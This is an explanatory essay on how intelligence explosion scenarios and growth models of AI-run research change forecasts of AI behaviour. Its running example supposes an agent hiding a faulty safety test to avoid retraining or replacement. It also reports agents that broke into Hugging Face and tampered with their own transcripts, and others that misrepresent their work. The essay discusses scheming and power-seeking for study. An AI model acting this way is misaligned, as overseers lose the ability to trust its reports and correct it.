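# How intelligence explosion scenarios change forecasts of advanced AI behaviour

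## What is being forecast, and three assumptions about the world

Forecasts of advanced AI behaviour estimate what a capable AI system will do once it is in use, including whether it will follow instructions, admit mistakes, accept correction or mislead the people in charge of it. Every forecast rests on a background assumption about the world in which the AI acts, which covers the pace of AI progress, rival AI systems, the people who oversee the AI and the institutions around them. Experts disagree sharply about the pace. AI may keep improving at roughly its present rate, or AI systems may take over so much of AI research that years of progress happen within months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A system that behaves well at the present pace may behave differently during an explosion.

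Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, in its own research department. The agent finds evidence that one of its safety tests was faulty and that the agent should have failed it. Will it knowingly conceal this? *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes developers that already run tens of thousands of agents internally, while people review less than 0.01 per cent of what the agents do. Concealment is plausible too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents working on a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

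An agent concealing a fault has to keep it hidden through audits and repeated tests until its successor, the system that will replace it, arrives. If reviewers have a 2 per cent chance of finding the fault in any given week (an invented figure, for illustration), the probability of the fault staying hidden is 96 per cent over two weeks and 12 per cent over two years. An agent that weighs the risk of exposure therefore has less to fear when its replacement is near. It also has less time to gain anything from hiding the fault, unless the successor would go on pursuing the same goals. A short deadline could make the agent either more or less likely to hide the fault, so a forecast of its behaviour has to specify when the successor will arrive.

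The word "knowingly" also needs care. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) warns against treating outputs labelled "deception" as proof of an inner intention, because incompatible accounts of how a model works can fit the same output. A usable forecast names something an investigator could check. Here, the forecast would be that the agent's log shows it opened the faulty result, its report on the test omits that result, and neither its instructions nor a length limit explains the omission.

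### Capability, disposition and behaviour

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". To conceal the faulty test, the agent must be able to recognise what the evidence means, work out what its reviewers will look at and write a report that passes their review.

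Disposition, which many researchers call propensity, is what a system tends to do. A system can be capable of something and have no tendency to do it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. Behaviour is what the system does in a given situation, with a particular reviewer, deadline and set of permissions.

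Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and disposition into mathematics. For capability they start from a standard model in psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. A disposition can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

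P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the disposition, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so both miss the option with the highest average payoff, even though the averages are easy to calculate.

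The team tested six families of language models after pushing their dispositions up or down. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used to make them, and capability and disposition together predicted it better than either alone. The test questions were deliberately easy and covered four traits: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Answering such questions is very different from hiding a safety problem, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models would hide one, but they are evidence against forecasting behaviour from capability alone.

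The situation matters just as much. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They like money equally in both cases, but picking up the cheque takes far less effort. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between fully and practically aligned AI. Misaligned behaviour, in his usage, is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that results from a problem with its objectives rather than from incompetence. A fully aligned system would never behave this way on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system never does so on the inputs it will in fact receive.

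The background assumption helps to determine which inputs the agent will receive. An agent that drafts code for a weekly human review may never have occasion to conceal anything serious. If the same agent, unchanged, is given the job of approving its successor's safety tests overnight, it will have that occasion. A good record in the first job is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave in the second. The forecaster needs to know whether the agent could hide a fault, how strongly it tends to be candid, and what circumstances it will meet.

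### Static world, gradual change and intelligence explosion

A static world is one in which everything except the AI under study stays close to how it is today, including rival systems, reviewers, laws and testing tools. This is a simplification, and hardly anyone expects it to hold true. Forecasters mostly make this assumption by omission, when they think hard about the AI but don't consider its surroundings.

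Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, called this the default way of reasoning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental work. He added that "almost everyone agrees" the world will be importantly different by the time advanced AGI arrives. A reader on the Alignment Forum disputed this, saying their own default was that the world would not look very different in strategically relevant ways. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident and had generalised from people he had talked to. The exchange weakens his "almost everyone" claim, but the reader ruled out only large strategic changes, which is a weaker assumption than a world that does not change at all. Some analysts adopt the simplification on purpose. In nearcasting, they answer questions about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society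 profoundly, as if it arrived in a world otherwise similar to today's.

Gradual change is the assumption that AI improves at roughly today's pace while people and institutions adapt. Gradual change can still be fast. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and two more years of it would give the agent in the example a far more capable successor. Its overseers would also have had two years to improve their monitoring, rerun old tests and learn from other companies' accidents.

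Heavy use of AI in research is compatible with gradual change. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts considered several ways automation might go. In one, Amdahl's law applies, so the parts of research that AI does not speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI instantly completed work that used to take half of a project's time, the project would finish only twice as fast. In another, progress continues to require new kinds of human contribution as AI takes over the old ones. People then stay central to the work, though it may still move very quickly.

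Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the workshop's version, AI first makes research perhaps 20 per cent more productive, then ten times as productive, then a hundred times, as each improvement helps to produce the next and human involvement falls towards zero. The workshop also considered a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the results are too small to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off. The acceleration, rather than the share of work AI does, therefore distinguishes an explosion from a fizzle. Participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Readers often associate this split with the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

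For the agent with the faulty test, the explosion changes both the arrival date of a better model and oversight, which is people's ability to see, understand and correct what an AI does. A safety board that meets once a month will meet about 24 times if the successor is two years away, but may not meet at all if it is two weeks away.

### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and his article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), often cited as 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His article opens with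 the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

His argument needs a step that he left implicit. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the design process has to repeat, with one AI building a second and the second a third. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon run out. Pistillo and colleagues reserve it for a state in which agents can design and develop their successors autonomously. The process is already under way in Ord's sense but still a company ambition in the narrower one, so a claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" is unclear unless the speaker says which sense is meant. Ord calls the time needed to get from one AI system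 to the better one it helped build the "generation time".

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. It is a separate matter from the date at which AI reaches human level. Someone can expect that date to be decades off and the takeoff to last a month, or expect human-level AI next year and a takeoff of twenty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple model, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out as:

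dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which intelligence I grows. O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is the system's resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system contributes proportionally more effort and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall objects that R may rise as well, because the easy improvements come first. If a system twice as intelligent does twice the research but finds each improvement twice as hard, the effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate, with no explosion. He also argues that a system which only rewrites itself must run into limits, because its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, its hardware caps its speed, and better data has to come from outside. This second argument is weaker against AI research as companies now practise it, because their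 agents run experiments and learn from the results. Rising difficulty remains a serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues count diminishing returns among the main frictions that could prevent an explosion, along with limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that simply take time.

### Why different goals share the same means

An AI does not have to value power for its own sake to have a reason to seek it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off or gives it different goals, and more of it with money, computing power and access to other systems. Bostrom used the name instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which very different final goals make the same intermediate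 steps useful. Carlsmith cites a small experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The AIs earned rewards only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. For the agent with the faulty test, disclosure might lead to retraining or replacement, either of which could interfere with almost any goal it has.

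Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival: staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The scope of the goal also matters, since fetching coffee gives an agent a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives. Carlsmith accepts that ethics and circumstances restrain people, but he expects the restraint to weaken where power is easy to get. He also lists this part of his case among those where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

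Thorstad mainly objects to the claim that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and his objection to that claim is strong. It does less to rule out that an AI would conceal one test result, because the AI would only have to care somewhat more about avoiding retraining than about being candid on that occasion. Forecasters should take from his objection that they need to find out how much weight the AI gives to honesty, because no general argument about useful means can establish this.

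Scheming is a more specific worry, that an AI will behave well in training or under observation in order to gain power later. Thorstad grants that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to help itself by announcing the plan. But much concealment involves no scheming. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. An agent might hide the faulty test merely to get its current task marked as complete, whereas a scheming agent would hide it to protect a later opportunity to gain power. The agent may still be running when that opportunity comes if its successor is two years away. If the successor is only two weeks away, scheming makes sense mainly when the agent can act almost at once or the successor will share its goals.

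## Setting up a comparison in which only the background differs

To see how much an intelligence explosion would change a forecast, a forecaster asks the same question about the same AI in different worlds. This is hard because people who imagine a world with faster AI progress tend to imagine a smarter AI too. If the answer then changes, nobody can tell whether the faster progress or the smarter AI changed it.

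### What stays the same

Every world must have the same actor, behaviour, time window and standard for what counts as evidence of the behaviour. In the example of the faulty safety test, the actor is one agent with the same training, instructions and permissions throughout. The agent also needs to know when its successor is due. If it doesn't, the date can't affect its decision, and the background can affect its behaviour only through the work it receives and the people who check it.

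The behaviour is leaving the faulty result out of the report, and the evidence again comes from the agent's log and instructions. Whether anyone later finds the fault is a separate question, because with fewer reviewers, concealment could succeed more often even if agents attempted it no more often.

A badly chosen time window can distort the comparison. Suppose the agent files one report a day and has a 1 per cent chance of concealing something in each (invented figures). The probability of at least one concealment is 13 per cent over two weeks and more than 99.9 per cent over two years. A forecaster who asked what the agent would do "before its successor arrives" would find far more concealment in the slower world, although the agent behaves identically in both. Asking about a single report, filed within seven days of opening the faulty result, avoids the problem.

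### What changes

Five background variables then need a value in each world: the pace of progress, the generation time, the number of leading AIs, the share of work that people review, and how far AI has spread through the economy.

People easily confuse the pace of AI progress, which is how much AI improves in a given time, with its smoothness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the two in its background assumptions. It lists the possibility that AI-run research will accelerate progress separately from "approximate continuity", the assumption that capability will not jump as long as computing power and research effort change continuously. Both can hold during an intelligence explosion. If AI systems supply the research effort, that effort can increase rapidly, and capability can rise steeply with it without making a jump of its own.

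Generation time can vary even at a fixed pace. A company might replace its agent every week with a slightly better one, or every year with a much better one. Generation time determines how long an agent that is hiding a fault has to keep it hidden.

The number of leading AIs matters because a company can ask a rival's model to audit its own, if the rival has a good enough one. Faster progress can leave one AI far ahead even if the time gap between companies stays the same. If AI improved 52 times as fast as it does now, a company one week behind would be behind by as much progress as AI now makes in a year.

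The share of work that people review depends on how many reviewers there are and how much the agents produce. If a company's staff check one safety report in ten, and its agents start producing a hundred times as many reports, the same staff can check only one in a thousand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts a similar problem for society, because an explosion would require decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them.

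How far AI has spread through the economy affects how many outsiders depend on the model and might notice a fault in it. Better AI doesn't automatically spread faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has pointed out that designing a vaccine can take a day while getting permission to sell it takes years. A reader discussing *Heretical thoughts on AI* concluded that forecasters shouldn't treat an argument that AI will change the economy slowly as evidence that AI itself will improve slowly.

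The variables constrain one another, so some combinations are hard to believe. If a company's agents produced a hundred times as many reports, it could keep checking a tenth of them only if it had a hundred times as many reviewers, or reviewers who worked a hundred times as fast.

### The concealment question in three worlds

With invented values for the variables, the question reads as follows.

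- Static world: Apart from this agent, AI stays as it is today, and no successor is due. Four companies have leading AIs, none of which improves. People check one safety report in ten against the logs, and businesses use AI as much as they do now. What is the probability that, within seven days of opening the faulty result, the agent files a report that leaves it out, with no instruction or length limit to explain the omission?

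- Gradual change: AI improves at today's pace, and the agent's successor is due in two years. Four companies have leading AIs and improve them at about the same rate. Better tools now allow people to check one safety report in five against the logs, and most large businesses have come to rely on AI for office work. What is the probability that, within seven days of opening the faulty result, the agent files a report that leaves it out, with no instruction or length limit to explain the omission?

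- Intelligence explosion: AI-run research packs two years of progress into two weeks, and the agent's successor is due in two weeks. One company leads, and its nearest rival is a week behind. People check one safety report in a thousand against the logs, and businesses outside the AI industry use AI as much as they do now. What is the probability that, within seven days of opening the faulty result, the agent files a report that leaves it out, with no instruction or length limit to explain the omission?

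If the answers differ, the forecaster can look for the cause by changing one variable at a time. For example, one variant of the explosion scenario would keep the successor two weeks away but have people check one report in ten. This scenario may be unrealistic, but it separates the effect of early replacement from the effect of limited review.

The probability that one report conceals a fault also doesn't give the total amount of concealment. If agents in the explosion file a hundred times as many reports and are a tenth as likely to conceal a fault in each, there will still be ten times as many concealments.

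### Combining the answers

Each answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of the behaviour given that the stated world is the real one. A standard rule of probability combines them:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(behaviour | world) × P(world)

Σ means that the forecaster calculates the product for each world and adds up the results. To estimate P(behaviour | world), the forecaster assumes that the world is real and asks what this agent would do in it. Someone who thinks an explosion very unlikely must still answer as if one were under way. P(world) is the probability that the agent will meet the faulty test in that world. This estimate relies mostly on research on AI progress and depends little on the agent's honesty. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an explosion is coming and still agree on what the agent would do in one.

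The rule works only if the worlds don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The three assumptions don't meet this condition. Taken literally, the static world has a probability of almost zero, so it is useful as a baseline but adds next to nothing to the sum. The assumptions also leave out change that is too fast to count as gradual but too slow to count as an explosion. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes feedback loops of this kind, which could speed up social change 10 or even 100 times but might take 5 to 20 years to do it.

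Progress might also level off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) judges, with low confidence, that AI is unlikely to stall at exactly human level. It considers it more likely that AI will plateau before AGI or pass fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. A forecaster can either broaden the definitions to cover these cases or add more worlds to the sum. The paper recommends keeping a varied set of scenarios and revising their plausibility as new measurements arrive.

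### Nearcasting and the company Magma

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out one background in detail. He found it hard to know what to fund, because many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. He used a method he called nearcasting to get a clearer answer for at least one version of the future. He adapted the name from nowcasting, which the polling site FiveThirtyEight did when it estimated who would win an election if it were held that day.

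Magma is an invented AI company that Karnofsky borrowed from an analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Its leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year. They train their systems by trial and error, with people rewarding good results on a wide range of tasks, and know little about what goes on inside them. AI already has many commercial uses, but it can't yet run science without people, and economic growth remains below 30 per cent a year, a rate Karnofsky puts at very roughly ten times the current one.

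Karnofsky holds all of this fixed and lets Magma's decisions vary. The company can hold its AI back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe system. It has to decide how to spend that time and what to use the AI for afterwards. If the agent with the faulty test worked at Magma, its overseers could have up to two extra years to recheck its work before its successor went into use. Anyone forecasting concealment at Magma would therefore be assuming unusually patient overseers, and the forecast might not apply to a company in a close race.

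He chose this set-up partly because one company facing a single momentous decision is easier to picture than one repeatedly deciding whether to release a slightly more dangerous system. He also thought it covered the most urgent cases. If transformative AI arrives very soon, the world will still look much like today's and people will have little time to react, so they gain most from having thought ahead. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show how its conclusions change, though he didn't consider this a "good" way of learning from experience.

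Karnofsky noted that his set-up implies a very fast takeoff, because transformative AI is a year away and the world is still much like today's. He expected the real transition to be less abrupt. The Magma case therefore assumes a nearly static world only until the AI is ready. Anyone who keeps the same background after that point assumes that an intelligence explosion will not change Magma's rivals and reviewers, and needs to argue for that assumption.

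A nearcast can be useful without a track record, because its assumptions are explicit enough for someone else to change one and see what follows. Two researchers who extended the Magma case proposed doing this, and warned that people would take such stories too seriously. One reader objected that the word "nearcasting" felt "pretty fake", and suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection to the name is fair, because nowcasting has a record of successful forecasts in fields such as elections and weather, where results soon show who was right, and nearcasting has nothing comparable. Karnofsky himself expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight.

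### Calendar dates and capability levels

Karnofsky fixed how close Magma was to transformative AI and left the year open. Many forecasting questions, such as "Will AI agents conceal faults in 2030?", instead specify the year but not how advanced the AI will be. Under gradual change, the agents of 2030 might be a few generations ahead of today's, while after an explosion they could be hundreds of generations ahead. Comparing the answers for these two backgrounds would mix the effect of the background with the effect of a far more capable agent.

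Even a small difference in capability could matter for concealment. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions would wait, because its operators might still catch it, while an AI certain of hiding everything would act. He thought the two might be only hours apart. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to match the agents closely on their ability to hide things as well as on general capability.

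A forecaster can use a date if they also state the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a scenario from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that gives both. In the scenario, AI systems are comparable to human remote workers by 2030 but still largely lag behind people at physical tasks. They reach that point through continued exponential gains, algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI coding assistants. To use the scenario for the concealment question, a forecaster would still have to decide how much of the agents' work people review and how soon each system is replaced by the next.

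### What "slow takeoff" means

A related mistake is to read "slow takeoff" as a prediction that advanced AI will arrive late. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, admits in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* to having long misread it this way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the term, defined it in 2018 as a takeoff in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the present rate.

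A slow takeoff can even mean more capable AI sooner. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander overlays the curves for slow and fast takeoff and finds the slow one higher at every point. In the slow case AI improves steadily, while in the fast case it stays weak until a sudden leap.

Yudkowsky rejected that picture when he and Christiano debated takeoff in an online chat in September 2021. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later. He also asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that he would be wrong if this meant structures enclosing the sun by 2025, but not if it only meant things felt crazy. Yudkowsky pointed out that a four-year doubling could just as well begin in 2025 as in 2055, since the definition specifies the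 order of events but not the starting date.

The slow takeoff Christiano described would still be fast. He said that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all of them would fit into a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. Real research would hit some limit before then, but a few such doublings would already be an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who reads "slow takeoff" and fills in the values for gradual change may therefore be describing a different scenario from Christiano's.

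Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also separates speed from continuity, and treats continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is. The simplest remedy for a forecast is to describe the takeoff as months-long or years-long and give the starting date separately.

Another weakness of Christiano's definition is that it measures takeoff by economic output. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe well before growth speeds up. An agent could likewise be approving its successor's safety tests while economic growth still looked normal.

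### The static world inside single-AI stories

Some of the best-known stories about advanced AI follow one system that suddenly surpasses everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's version, in which people are unlikely to restrain a rapidly self-improving AI for long, and the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI may largely decide the future. Such stories describe the intelligence explosion in detail but often leave out what everyone else has been doing, so readers assume the rest of the world is as they know it.

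In Bostrom's diagram of takeoff, the lines for human ability and for civilisation's overall ability stay flat while one project's AI climbs past them. The economist Robin Hanson inferred that the project must be keeping its innovations to itself and that everyone else's tools must hardly be improving. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2018. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before AGI arrived, whereas others seemed to picture a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel suggests that by the time a single system can do everything a person can, AI may already outperform people at most tasks.

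Yudkowsky has two reasons for expecting the world to look ordinary until late. He compares AI to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. He also expects regulation to stop useful but limited AI from changing the economy much. Someone who accepts both points has an argument for a nearly static background, which critics can challenge. A very short takeoff would also justify a static background, since laws and rival companies can't change much in a few hours. But this applies only during the takeoff, and forecasters still need to describe the years before it.

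In accounts of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the main danger comes from changes in the surrounding world. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes these accounts as ones in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests, without any sudden takeover. To compare such an account with a single-AI story, a forecaster has to find or supply a value for each of the five variables in both.

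The reviewers' tools may matter most for the concealment question. Hiding the fault looks easy in a story where the agent has future abilities but its reviewers still use today's tools. If the reviewers have auditing systems nearly as capable as the agent, as they well might after several years of gradual change, the same agent is much more likely to be caught.

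## Estimating how fast AI-run research could accelerate

The pace of progress and the generation time in an intelligence explosion both depend on how the results of AI-run research affect further research. Progress accelerates only if the gains from a larger AI workforce outweigh the rising difficulty that Benthall pointed to. Researchers can compare the two effects using a growth law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and several have since fitted versions of it to data on AI.

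### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful mental work AI systems get out of a given amount of computing power. The law is:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

E is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but the real value is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. At β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once software is four times as good. The constant k is the general productivity of research.

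While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AIs do all of it, as well as people could, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth continues at a steady rate, and if β is larger, growth slows. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, so that progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different number that passes 1 at the same point.)

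Researchers can estimate the ratio, r, before AIs do any research. Under the law, when research effort grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r times that rate. If software has doubled twice for every doubling of research effort, r is about 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two such AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the two AIs write the next three in a month and a half, and each later doubling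 takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

Taken literally, the faster case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, but Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do. They see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability, since humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

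### Ten doublings and the time between generations

Suppose, for illustration, that software has to improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The total time depends heavily on how much faster or slower the later doublings are.

| Length of each doubling | Time for all ten | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 120 months | 12 months |
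| 80 per cent of the one before | about 54 months | about 7 weeks |
| Half the one before | about 24 months | about 17 hours |
| Half the one before, but never under 3 months | 42 months | 3 months |

Under the growth law, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The 80 per cent case corresponds to an r of about 1.5 if λ is 1. Halving the time at every step would require λ = 1 and β = 0, which means research never gets harder. The 24-month figure is therefore an extreme case even if there are no practical obstacles.

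The three-month minimum adds 18 months to that extreme case, but it would add only about three months to the 80 per cent case. Such a limit most slows the processes that would otherwise accelerate the most. Under the minimum, progress in the last row becomes steady again from the third doubling onwards, at four times its original pace.

Ord argued in August 2026 that some such minimum is likely, because people or AIs have to train each new system and put it to work before it can contribute to research. He compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps.

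Equations that treat AI progress as continuous leave out these steps. With r above 1, they predict infinite growth by a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time has any minimum above zero, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Infinite growth would require generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Times that keep halving would be short enough because their total is finite, like that of Christiano's doublings, but times of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit.

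Hardly anyone working on these models expects infinite growth, so the argument is more useful for the course of events it suggests. Ord describes a first phase in which progress grows at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can't fall much further, growth continues at a steady but far higher rate until it levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. Ord finds a minimum generation time plausible because the very fast loops improve only a small part of the system. For instance, an agent can rewrite its software tools within seconds, but the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

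A minimum generation time still allows very rapid progress, because one generation can bring more than one doubling. Suppose every generation takes three months and four generations bring one, two, three and four doublings in turn. All ten doublings then take one year, and the agent with the faulty safety test has only four successors. Ord himself warns that research running at a constant ten times its present speed would produce a decade of progress each year, without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

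### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Epoch compared how fast various algorithms became more efficient with how fast the number of people working on them grew. Its central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for how efficiently AI systems learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Image recognition is the closest of these to today's leading AI, and its range includes values both above and below 1.

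The pair then adjusted the estimates upward by judgement. They applied a factor of up to two because some improvements, such as better training and better prompting, multiply each other's effects. They allowed up to another factor of two because the measurements capture efficiency but mostly miss new abilities. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4.

Forethought lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and each increase in scale opened up new easy improvements, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from better hardware. Forethought concludes that a software-driven explosion is at least decently likely if AIs take over all the research. The range is consistent with that conclusion, but also with an acceleration that dies out.

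Software progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and that millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, perhaps comparable to the present yearly gain from software and hardware combined. If r is instead 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

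When r is close to the threshold, its exact value matters less in the short run than the debate about it suggests. Starting again from a one-month doubling, ten doublings take about 14 months if r is 0.9 and about 8 months if r is 1.1. Although progress eventually fizzles in the first case and explodes in the second, it is very rapid over the first year in both. The initial speed is therefore often more important than r for forecasting an agent's behaviour over the next year.

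Chan and 21 colleagues reached a similar view in the paper that the research organisation GovAI published on 28 September 2026. They rely on an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

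The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that concern about an intelligence explosion reaches well into the field. The paper is weaker as independent evidence about r, because Eth and Davidson are among its authors. The group also stresses that its estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Ho and Whitfill titled their own analysis *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

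Better measurements might not settle the question either. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited stretch of progress can't prove that an explosion will continue, because returns may change later. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration during the period it covers, and weaker evidence of acceleration afterward.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The growth law counts only researchers as research effort, but AI research also needs chips for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers could end up queuing for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore define research effort as a combination of the two:

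E = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power available for research, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and γ is the weight given to computing power. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other.

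Suppose that K and L both start at 1, that γ is 0.5, and that the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. With σ at 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. With σ at 0.5, it almost doubles, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

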